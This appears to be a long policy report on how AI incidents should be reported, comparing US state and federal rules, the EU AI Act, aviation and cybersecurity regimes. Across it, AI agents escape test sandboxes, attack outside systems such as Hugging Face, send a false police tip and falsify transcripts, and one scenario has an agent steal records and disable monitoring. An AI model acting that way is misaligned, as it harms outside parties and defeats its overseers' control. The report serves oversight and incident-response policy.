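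AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. By the end of the year, the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. These controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January, the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

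An auditor hired under the accord might well find an escape in old transcripts, but the milestones the White House announced do not include a process for reporting incidents to the government or affected parties. The milestones also apply only to the companies that signed, and a small evaluation contractor is unlikely to be one of them.

### State laws

California's SB 53 sets the clearest reporting duty in the United States. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours.

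The report is short. It gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. The developer may amend the report later. An investigator would want more evidence than this, but a developer could probably supply what is required within a day or two of deciding that the event qualified.

California exempts the reports from public records requests. The state may still share them with its legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and security when it does. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies. The law protects the reports fairly well from journalists and competitors, but it does not guarantee that a regulator will never use a report against the company that sent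 it.

Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the office, so an affected party could report one without waiting for the developer. However, the office has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review others. The affected party would also need to know that a frontier model was involved, and it often doesn't.

New York gives developers much less time. Under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, they must report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after finding it. If the tip had met the definition of a critical safety incident, a nine-day wait would have met California's deadline but missed New York's by six days.

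Neither deadline does much to make a developer recognise an incident quickly, because its lawyers can argue that the company did not discover a critical safety incident until it had decided that the event met the definition.

California and New York set different recipients and deadlines for reports, so a developer in Illinois should check Illinois's SB 315 for the recipient and deadline rather than assume they match either state's.

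### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers send their reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act gives no number of days, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice does:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
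- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights

Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is a better starting point than the discovery of a "critical" incident, because investigators can usually date when the company became aware. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's reporting period would have started around 20 July, when its responders found the stolen credentials. If the Code covered the attack, a report would have been due by 25 July.

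A company has twice as long to report a death as to report a cyberattack, because a cyberattack can spread to other systems within hours. It may also take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

After the first report, the Code requires the company to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The company must also keep its records for at least five years. An operator that kept its transcripts for only two years could lose the underlying evidence while it still had to keep the paperwork.

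OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and Meta declined to. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, including its vaguer reporting deadline. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so it can now enforce the duty to report. The public accounts of the 2026 incidents give no date for any report to the AI Office. The Act protects confidential information, so the Office could have received several reports without outsiders knowing.

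The United Kingdom has no equivalent duty. Developers can share information with AISI, which tests their models under voluntary arrangements. When AISI's own test went wrong in July, it told GitHub and published an account within a week of the alert, so voluntary reports can be prompt. But AISI is a public body whose purpose is to study such events, and a company about to raise money or sell shares has much stronger reasons to wait.

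### What companies share with one another

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to share safety information. According to the Forum's slides for NIST, the agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to the same slides.

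A sandbox escape does not fit neatly into these categories. The vulnerability is often in the sandbox rather than the model, and the threat comes from the model, which is attacking someone else's system. The escape might qualify as a dangerous cyber capability if the agent did something impressive. But if a contractor left a network route open by mistake, the escape demonstrates no new capability, even though other companies could easily make the same mistake. Members may well discuss such cases anyway, but evaluation contractors and affected parties are not members.

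The Forum advises governments against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. The advice is reasonable for a final report but not for a first notice. The Forum also advises against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This is more persuasive, because an engineer who wants to tell a competitor about a weakness in a shared tool will hesitate if the conversation could start a legal deadline for reporting it.

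### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, the department could then order companies to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

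The bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack happened during a structured test, and most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released. The AISI case and Anthropic's three July disclosures also came from tests.

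The exclusion is sensible because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and the department has no use for a report each time they succeed. But it should stop applying when an agent reaches a real outside system, because the owner of that system never agreed to take part in a test.

The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Under the bill's current limits, a small company whose agent broke into a hospital would not have to report it.

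The broader FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would extend to unreleased models, which the Kill Switch Act does not cover.

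The bill's sponsors disagree about what should happen to state laws. As introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Supporters can argue that a company dealing with an intrusion should not have to meet a different deadline in every state, which would be a good argument if the federal deadline were at least as short as the state ones. If it were longer, a weaker federal rule could replace New York's 72-hour deadline, depending on how courts interpreted "new".

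Trahan now wants the federal law to be a floor. Her outline, published on 19 November, would keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Lieu would also reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own on testing, auditing and disclosure. A federal floor would leave companies with some duplicate paperwork, but states could continue to require faster reports.

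Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Trump can still veto what they pass, so Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Two other proposals would come closer to covering agent incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of autonomous agents. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would support voluntary reports of flaws and vulnerabilities.

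Congress is also considering bills that could make companies more guarded about what they report. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking incidents. Affected parties deserve a way to recover their losses, but Hoefer warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors could also use candid incident reports. If Congress creates a right to sue without deciding how courts may use these reports, it will give companies another reason to keep voluntary reports vague.

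### One escape, from California to Frankfurt

Suppose Example Evaluations, the contractor in the krone escape, is in California, and Example Rates is in Frankfurt. The developer is also in California, sells its released models in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. The agent ran on an unreleased test build. As in the first notice, it changed the krone rate on 3 November 2026.

Example Evaluations is not a frontier developer, so SB 53 does not require it to report. The developer has no clear duty either, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the developer. In Europe, one false exchange rate is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. A cautious lawyer might treat the event as a cyberattack under the Code, but another could reply that the test build was never on the EU market and the damage was small. The Force wants AI companies to disclose immediately, but it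 has not made clear whether this includes a contractor. The Kill Switch Act would not help even if it were already law, since the escape happened in a structured test.

Under the October practices, Example Evaluations should warn Example Rates, share what it learned with the developer, and report to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. All of these steps are voluntary. If Example Evaluations tells nobody, the false rate could stay in place for days without anyone clearly breaking an AI-specific law.

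In a more serious version, the agent also copies customer records from Example Rates and disables the developer's monitoring to hide the theft. The developer learns of this on the same day and decides to treat the event as reportable everywhere. The duties and requests now look like this:

- The Force wants a report immediately but has not yet opened a finished reporting process.
- The AI Office should receive a report by 8 November, under the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks.
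- California's Office of Emergency Services should receive one by 18 November.
- CAISSI and the NSA's centre would like voluntary reports after the mandatory ones.
- Example Rates may have to notify a German data protection authority under general privacy law, once it knows about the theft.

If the same thing happened in January, a developer covered by New York's law would also have to report there within 72 hours. Most of these reports would describe the same agent, key and stolen records, but each recipient could ask for them in a different form. The engineers who could answer the questions would also be trying to find out whether other agents had escaped.

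The developer can meet these deadlines only if its contractor, Example Evaluations, tells it what happened. The AI laws in the table do not require the contractor to do so, so any such duty would have to come from their contract. If the contractor waits until 20 November, the developer's reporting periods in California and the EU start that day, 17 days after the theft.

Even if every mandatory report arrives on time, Example Rates may still not know about the incident. These rules don't require California's office or the AI Office to warn the Frankfurt company, and the German privacy deadline doesn't start until the company learns of the theft. Meanwhile, its customers are still using the false krone rate, and the stolen key still works.

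## What aviation reporting has shown

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system then existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

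An evaluation contractor that finds one of its sandboxes open to the internet today is in the position United was in. It can warn its own staff and its client, but it has no duty to tell other contractors and no established way to do so confidentially.

### Why aviation has several channels

The United States now has at least five routes for reporting aviation safety problems. Only one sends reports mainly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can punish pilots and airlines.

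| Channel | Who reports | Receiving body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notice | Aircraft operator | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator | Investigation and recommendations |
| Confidential report | Pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else | Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by the space agency NASA | Alerts and a public database |
| Company crew report | Employees | A committee of the employer, the FAA and usually a union | Corrective action, normally without punishment |
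| Pooled flight data | Airlines | A shared analysis programme, ASIAS | Warnings of patterns across airlines |
| Self-disclosure | Companies that have broken a rule | FAA | Correction under FAA supervision |

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require an operator to notify the NTSB of an accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also report certain incidents even if nobody was hurt, such as a flight control failure or an in-flight fire. The NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) added more incidents to the list. The regulations also cover preserving wreckage and records. The operator has ten days to send a written report on an accident, so the first notice can be short.

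A captain can recognise a fire without knowing what caused it. Similarly, if the criteria for reporting AI incidents were based on observable facts, people would be able to recognise a reportable incident without knowing its cause.

The international rules for investigating aviation accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. No such arrangement exists for AI incidents that cross borders, such as an agent escaping its sandbox in California and changing a company's data in Frankfurt.

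The NTSB cannot make rules or fine anyone, so it can more easily criticise the regulator, the FAA. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, NTSB investigators found that the design of the airspace, for which the FAA is responsible, posed an "intolerable risk".

Pooled flight data reveals problems that a single airline might dismiss as one-offs. If aircraft from four airlines get the same ground-proximity warning on the same approach, each airline may blame its own crew, but an analyst with data from all four would suspect the approach. The airlines supply the data on the condition that the FAA will not use it to punish them. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) instead gives companies a way to admit apparent violations of FAA rules. Individual pilots have a separate route.

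The FAA started its confidential reporting programme in 1975. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided the programme would work much better if NASA, which has no power over a pilot's licence, received and analysed the reports, because people would report more if they could stay anonymous.

### One confidential report, from form to database

Suppose an airline captain, taxiing at night in heavy rain, turns onto a closed strip of pavement because she can't make out the painted X on it. She stops and turns round, and nobody is hurt. Going by NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules, her report would go through these steps:

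1. The captain describes the event on a form, online or on paper. A strip at the top holds her name and contact details. If she has already reported to her airline, the airline may forward a copy.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the NTSB and the FAA. In both cases the captain's name stays on it.
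3. If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can correct it, in this case the airport.
4. The analysts group the report with any others about the same event. One of them may phone the captain to clear up a detail.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify her and returns the strip as proof that she filed. It keeps no copy of the strip.
6. An analyst codes the report under standard headings, and somebody checks the coding. The record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

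Most reports get only the screening and a broad category. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% enter the database.

ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem. In 2023, it sent a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. It said it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway. The notice worked because the airport owned the pavement and was willing to repaint it.

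ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA counts over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 250 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines forward 85%. It puts the contract for processing them at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

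These figures are encouraging for an agency worried about receiving tens of thousands of AI reports. Experts can screen many reports quickly if they study only a minority in detail. But many agents' transcripts are too long to read in a few minutes, as one can with a pilot's account, so an AI version of ASRS would have to screen short summaries and ask for transcripts only when needed.

A body that receives confidential reports about agents would also have to decide what to do with the originals. NASA can destroy a pilot's form because the lesson is in the narrative, but an agent's trajectory is evidence that an investigator may need a year later to test a suspected cause. The ASRS model could still work for agents if the operator kept the trajectory and the receiving body kept only the de-identified account.

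### What the reporter gets in return

The captain gets two kinds of reporting protection. First, the FAA may not use her report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if all of the following are true:

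- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot once argued in court that his report should also spare him the penalty for a deliberate violation, and he lost.

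The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality in the 45 years NASA had run it. That is a strong record, though the system keeps most names only briefly, so it has few to leak at any time.

The 10-day limit gives people a personal reason to report promptly. It can start from the date when a pilot should have known what happened, so a pilot can't extend it by avoiding the facts. California gives AI developers 15 days from discovery to report, so a company has less reason to look for incidents.

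### How accident investigators work

The NTSB investigates accidents and the more serious incidents using evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's candour. Its investigators go to the site, read flight and maintenance records, and interview staff. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving an AI agency similar powers.

Airliners must carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder. Both can survive most crashes, and the NTSB reads them in its own laboratories, where its engineers also examine broken parts.

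In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX during Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after landing, so it recorded over the emergency and investigators had no audio of it. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours.

Laboratory work made up for some of the loss. The NTSB's engineers worked out from marks and damage on the panel that four bolts had been missing before the flight. Boeing could not produce any record of its staff removing the panel and had no explanation to offer, so an investigator without a laboratory could not have relied on the manufacturer instead.

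The NTSB needs manufacturers because nobody else knows their aircraft as well. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to supply technical experts, who work in groups led by NTSB investigators. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties may propose conclusions but do not vote on them. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after a Boeing executive discussed it with reporters.

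A manufacturer might steer an accident investigation towards causes that suit it. But OpenAI had far more control over METR and Redwood's investigation than a manufacturer has over an aviation one, including control over what they could publish. An AI incident investigator with its own laboratory and a party system could use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer that control.

US law also bars people from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they may still use its investigators' factual reports. This is a good compromise for the krone case, because Example Rates could prove when the agent changed the rate, and the contractor's frank analysis of its own mistakes would not be used against it.

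### Europe's compulsory reports

The European Union requires individuals as well as companies to report. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report certain safety occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They normally report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally send final results within three months. Companies and authorities must also run voluntary reporting channels for other safety concerns.

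The regulation protects reporters from punishment by their employer and by the state, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Aviation specialists call this approach "just culture".

Compulsory reporting should produce a fuller record than ASRS can, but it is hard to enforce when the only person who saw a mistake is the one who made it. That is probably why the regulation both requires people to report mistakes and protects those who do. The EU's AI Act does not require an engineer who notices an agent on the wrong network to report it, and it does not give the company a 72-hour deadline to pass on such a report.

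### Evidence that reporting improves safety

The direct evidence is individual repairs, such as the one in Los Angeles. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight, and the collision-avoidance systems that airliners carry. NASA runs the programme and made these claims while celebrating its fiftieth anniversary. It also conceded that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

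*An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies, 2009) describes the rate of fatal accidents per unit of travel as the best measure of aviation safety. This rate has fallen greatly since the 1970s, but airlines got better engines, navigation and training over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reports. It is reasonable to believe they helped, because some of the other improvements began with someone reporting a mistake.

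The number of reports doesn't measure safety either. The FAA warns against using ASRS reports to determine trends, because people choose whether to file and nobody verifies most of what they write. Flight data recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to reduced flying during the pandemic.

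Company reports have the same problem. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a safety group for charter operators, counted 210 crew reports in January and 146 in June. It suggests that winter weather, better safety and lower participation could each explain part of the fall. If an AI developer's reports fell by a third after it released a new model, the public could not tell from that drop whether the agents had improved. A regulator would also need to know the number of runs and check transcripts that had not been reported.

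Boeing was not candid with the FAA before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The two had learned in 2016 that MCAS would operate in a wider range of conditions than the FAA believed, but they did not tell the agency. As a result, manuals and training for airline pilots left out MCAS. Boeing's admission stands, although a jury later acquitted one of the two men of fraud.

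ASRS accepted reports throughout, but it could not have filled this gap early on because airline pilots did not know the software existed. Similarly, AI developers can know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not. Voluntary reports from outsiders cannot reveal those things, so someone independent needs access to the developers' records.

Reports can also fail to change anything. Before the Washington collision, the FAA had data on more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Helicopters still kept using the route. A reporting system needs someone responsible for acting on patterns in the reports, and a deadline for that person to respond.

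### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

**Personal risk** is much lower in AI. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die from it. An engineer who lets a test continue after an alert is in no physical danger, and the mistake may harm strangers, such as the moderator of a German wiki.

AI engineers also have no licence to protect. The FAA can reward a report by waiving a penalty it would otherwise impose, but no agency licenses people to run agents. An engineer is more likely to fear losing a job. The similar reporting system that NASA runs for US railways is a closer model, because agreements between the railways and their regulator can protect people who report from discipline by their employer as well as from fines. AI companies could sign agreements like these without waiting for Congress.

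Aviation and AI incidents also differ in liability. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, most aviation incidents lead to no liability, so crews face little legal risk in describing them. The same applies when an agent tries to escape and fails. But if an agent reaches an outside company, someone may have a legal claim, and a regulator's promise would not stop a private lawsuit.

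Aviation reports stay useful for longer because aircraft designs are stable. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for decades, so when one has a fault, the others may have the same fault. AI developers replace models within months, so a report about one model's behavior may soon be out of date, but a report about a badly configured sandbox could remain useful for years. Reports of AI incidents would therefore be more useful if they described the harness and sandbox in detail than if they only named the model.

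**Compulsory recorders** have no general equivalent in AI. Tamper-resistant logs are voluntary under the US practices, and each company chooses its own format. Some of the Hugging Face agents could make their transcripts show the wrong command, while a pilot cannot change the altitude that a flight data recorder shows. But a developer that keeps good logs has material no airline has, including the models' reasoning, and can search old runs for incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

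AI companies, like airlines, have a **shared interest in safety**, but competition weakens it. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, and airlines that fly the same aircraft need the same repairs. AI companies also share some risks, since many use the same cloud hosts and software packages. One company's disclosure can prompt another to check, as happened with Anthropic's July search. But a full account of an incident may reveal how a company trains its models or what its unreleased model can do, which rivals would like to know.

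Anonymity is also harder to protect when few organizations could be the source of a report. Removing the name, airline and date protects a captain who took a wrong turn at a large airport, because hundreds of captains could have done the same, but only a handful of companies could have run 1,200 agents on an unreleased model. For a large incident, an AI receiving body could promise to limit how others use the report, but it could not honestly promise that nobody would guess the source. Anonymity is more realistic for near misses at evaluation contractors and deployers, because there are far more of them.

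Finally, an AI alert needs a recipient with the power to act. A cloud host can close a network route, and a software vendor can repair its product. For the model's own behaviour, the developer may be the only such recipient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could handle some of the risks that AI reports uncover, and that reviewing their powers would show where new ones are needed. That would work for a bank's agent, because a financial regulator already oversees the bank, but it would help less with an escape from a developer's own test.

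### A national-security regime modelled partly on aviation

Ortega proposes a compulsory system for advanced AI models, drawing on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer would report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency would coordinate any emergency response needed.

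The agency could then investigate, with access to the developer's documents, the logs and some of the model's internals. It could order every relevant developer to make changes. In Ortega's example, an attacker uses a model to prepare deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer reports this six hours after discovering it, and the agency helps warn the grid's operator. The agency begins an investigation after 20 days and finds that the attacker got past a safety filter, so it makes developers test their systems against similar attacks.

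The definition improves on the state laws because it covers near misses and has the developer do much of the thinking before anything goes wrong. If the developer claims in its case that an agent cannot leave its sandbox, an escape disproves the claim even if it harms no one. But a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release to make sure it includes broad claims about the main threats.

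Ortega justifies the comparison with aviation on the grounds that the worst accidents and attacks in each field could kill thousands of people. This is a good argument for giving a government agency strong powers, but it does not show that developers will report as airlines do. Whether they will depends on the recorders, penalties and incentives that support the duty to report.

The proposal also lets one agency both investigate incidents and change the rules. In US aviation, the NTSB finds the cause and the FAA changes the rules, as Ortega notes, whereas the nuclear regulator does both. A single agency could act faster. But it would be investigating itself if one of its earlier orders had contributed to an incident, and engineers would be describing their mistakes to the body that could penalise their employer. Separate bodies would be better for AI, with a deadline for the regulator to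 answer the investigator's recommendations.

A larger gap is that Ortega's regime covers models only after public release, although he says that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. The unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would have had no national security case for the attack to weaken. To cover events like this, the duty would have to begin when a developer first gives a model tools and a sandbox.

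## What cybersecurity reporting has shown

Cybersecurity is easier to borrow from than aviation because AI developers employ security teams that already know how to report break-ins and software flaws. The field has reporting deadlines measured in hours and a well-tried procedure for getting flaws fixed. There is much less evidence that mandatory incident reports improve safety. Most reporting rules also assume that the organisation filing the report is the victim.

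### Compulsory incident notices

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies do not have to report under it until CISA publishes a final rule. In the EU, the NIS2 directive applies to companies in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected hardware. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents.

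| Rule | What makes an event reportable | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (draft rule) | Substantial loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability; serious disruption; a break-in through a supplier | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after it pays a ransom | Updates until the incident is over | CISA |
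| NIS2 | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others, including events that could cause these | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness; final report a month after that | National response team or regulator |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness; final report 14 days after a fix (flaws) or a month after the 72-hour report (incidents) | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
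| SEC rule | The incident is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Amendment when missing facts emerge | The public |

The CIRCIA row describes the draft in CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed its September target, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk reports that the final provisions and the effective date are still unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

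Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker becomes "aware" of an event once it is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that the event occurred. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) adds that the maker must do this assessment as soon as possible. CIRCIA's "reasonably believes" test is similar, and neither test allows a company to wait until it knows the cause.

The takeover of OpenAI's package server, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, would plausibly count as a substantial loss of integrity. If similar rules had applied, a 24-hour warning would have been due on 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed its tests, and a 72-hour report on 8 July, the day the agents escaped.

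A 24-hour deadline is realistic only because the first report is short. The Cyber Resilience Act's early warning must name the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available and, for an incident, state whether the maker suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The 72-hour report adds the assessment and the steps users should take.

The two EU laws also cover events that could cause serious harm but have not yet done so. If an agent slipped malicious code into a commercial product's security updates, the maker would have to report it even if no customer had installed the update. However, the Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products on the EU market. A downloadable coding agent would normally qualify, but Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) notes that software that users only access remotely does not necessarily qualify.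 An unreleased test build is even less likely to qualify.

The SEC's rule is the weakest model for agent incidents because it requires companies to report only material incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, and it has four business days to report the incident after deciding that it is. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. For a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a vandalised wiki or a false police tip would never be material, however much trouble it caused the people who had to deal with it.

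After the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule took effect in December 2023, several companies reported incidents under the heading for material incidents before they had decided whether the incidents were material. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to use another heading on the same form in such cases, so that investors could tell which incidents were material. A form for agent incidents should likewise have a box for "not yet assessed", so that people can report an incident early without mislabeling it.

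### Cost and duplication

CISA estimated that its draft rule would affect 316,244 organisations and cost $2.6 billion between 2023 and 2033, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government the rest. It expected 210,525 reports in that period, or fewer than one per organisation. The largest cost to industry was the time that every organisation would spend reading the rule, followed by the cost of preserving records. Both were larger than the cost of reporting. A duty limited to organisations that run capable agents with access to tools and networks would avoid much of this expense, because fewer people would have to read the rule.

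The government's share is about $5,700 a report, while NASA pays a contractor about $24 to process an aviation report. The figures aren't directly comparable, because CISA's includes building its systems and sharing what it learns. But an AI agency that budgeted only for processing reports would have little money left to act on them.

CISA's draft rule described benefits such as earlier warnings and better-informed software makers without quantifying them. The rule is not in force, so nobody can check them yet. There is also little evidence from Europe, because the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied only since 11 September 2026 and many EU countries were late in putting NIS2 into national law.

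There is much better evidence that reporting requirements duplicate each other. When CISA wrote its draft rule, more than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in effect, and all 50 states had data breach laws. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) counts 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department and that CIRCIA would also cover. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) criticises the draft for expanding the duty to report without harmonising it with existing requirements.

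CISA's answer is an exception that would let a company skip the CISA report if it had to send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time, and if the two agencies had a formal agreement to share it. This is sensible, but each company would have to confirm that an agreement covered its particular report, probably while still dealing with the incident.

The EU built a shared reporting portal for the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer reports once, to the response team in the country where it has its main EU establishment. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. In exceptional circumstances, the team can delay sharing the report for security reasons.

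According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to file again, and staff must type each notification into a web form. The portal will not accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, until a later phase. A portal for agent incidents should accept near-miss reports from the start, because a blocked or harmless escape may be the only warning before a damaging one.

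### Disclosing a software flaw

Security researchers and software makers have a separate routine for flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder tells the software's maker privately.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. If the maker doesn't answer, or many products share the flawed code, a coordinator can step in. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
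3. Everyone involved keeps the details secret for an agreed time, called an embargo. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, gives makers 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
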